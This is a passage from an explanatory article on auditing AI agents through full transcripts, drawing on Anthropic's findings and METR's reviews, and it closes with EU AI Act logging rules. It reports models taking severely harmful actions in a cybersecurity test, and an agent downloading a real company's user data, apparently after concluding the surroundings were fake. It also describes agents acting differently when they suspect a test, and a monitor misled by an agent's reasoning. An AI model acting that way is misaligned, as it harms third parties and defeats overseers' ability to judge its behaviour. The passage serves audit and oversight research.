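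The case also exposed a weakness in automated judges. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews runs afterwards, flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't see the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to judge that nothing was real. The internal research model's reasoning had the opposite effect. The monitor would probably have missed that incident if the model hadn't written about the harm it was causing. It therefore seems sensible to run a judge both with and without the agent's reasoning, and to have people review the runs where the two verdicts differ.

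These findings come from Anthropic's study of its own models. In the longer replays, another Claude model simulated the tool results, and language models graded most of the outcomes. The replays also began with a history that contained the agent's earlier misconduct. Anthropic points out that comparisons between edited and unedited replays are more reliable than any single percentage.

### Agents that suspect a test

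Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how serious this behaviour could be. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. An automated auditor was trying to provoke such actions, so these rates don't estimate how often they would happen in ordinary use. They do show that testing the right situation can reveal serious behaviour that earlier tests missed.

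In every harmful run, the model treated its surroundings as at least partly fake, and in this case they were. Language models now often suspect that they are being tested. This creates a shift between audit and use, because the agent in the audit is responding to signs of a test that its later work won't contain. An auditor can't assume that the shift biases results in a particular direction, because an agent that suspects a test may behave better than usual because someone is watching, or worse because it concludes that nobody can get hurt.

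Clues that a run is a test can be easy to overlook. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, contained a file path with the word "benchmark" in it, which researchers noticed only later. Auditors can remove such clues and search transcripts for words like "test" and "scenario", but an agent may suspect a test without writing so. Logs from real use are an independent check. If an agent double-checks payments in 95% of test runs but 60% of real ones, the test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in real use, whatever the reason for the difference.

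### Access and confidentiality

Outside auditors depend on developers for most of this material. Anthropic has asked METR to investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information.

Readers of an outside auditor's report can't inspect the evidence, so they need to know what the developer kept out of the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The report states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR (2026) also drew on unpublished material to review one of Anthropic's risk reports, and published both its original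 review and an updated one so readers can compare them.

Complete traces create a privacy problem. An agent that handles email or customer accounts records other people's messages and addresses, and in the Opus 4.7 incident the model downloaded data about a real company's users. Removing personal details before an audit protects these people, but it can also remove evidence. A transcript with every address blanked out may not show that an agent sent a customer's address to a stranger. Replacing each address with a consistent label would preserve the order of events, and a small group with supervised access could consult the originals when necessary.

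Publishing everything creates a different problem, because agents may find the answers online. Kapoor and colleagues released all their logs so that others could study them, and Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript. But in eight of Kapoor and colleagues' runs, web agents came across the correct answers in a published copy of the test or in a research paper. So auditors who want to score forecasts on new runs have to keep some tasks secret until the agent has attempted them. They can publish the forecasts in advance in sealed or encrypted form, so that nobody can change them later.

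### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and border control, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Other articles require providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as the times of use and the input data that led to a match. A log could therefore satisfy the article without containing everything an agent read, or enough to replay a run.

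Article 13 requires providers to give instructions to the organisations that use a system. These must cover the system's accuracy, its limitations, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and how to collect and interpret its logs. An audit of whole runs would be a good source for much of this information. An accuracy figure from isolated decisions would be far less informative about an agent that works through hundreds of steps.

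The Act originally applied these duties to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements for such uses to December 2027 at the latest, so the compliance date depends on the outcome of that proposal.

For most high-risk uses, Article 86 lets someone who is significantly harmed by a decision ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This can help someone contest a refused loan, but the lender doesn't have to show how the system behaves in other cases or over a long task. A regulator who wanted to know that would have to work from the logs.
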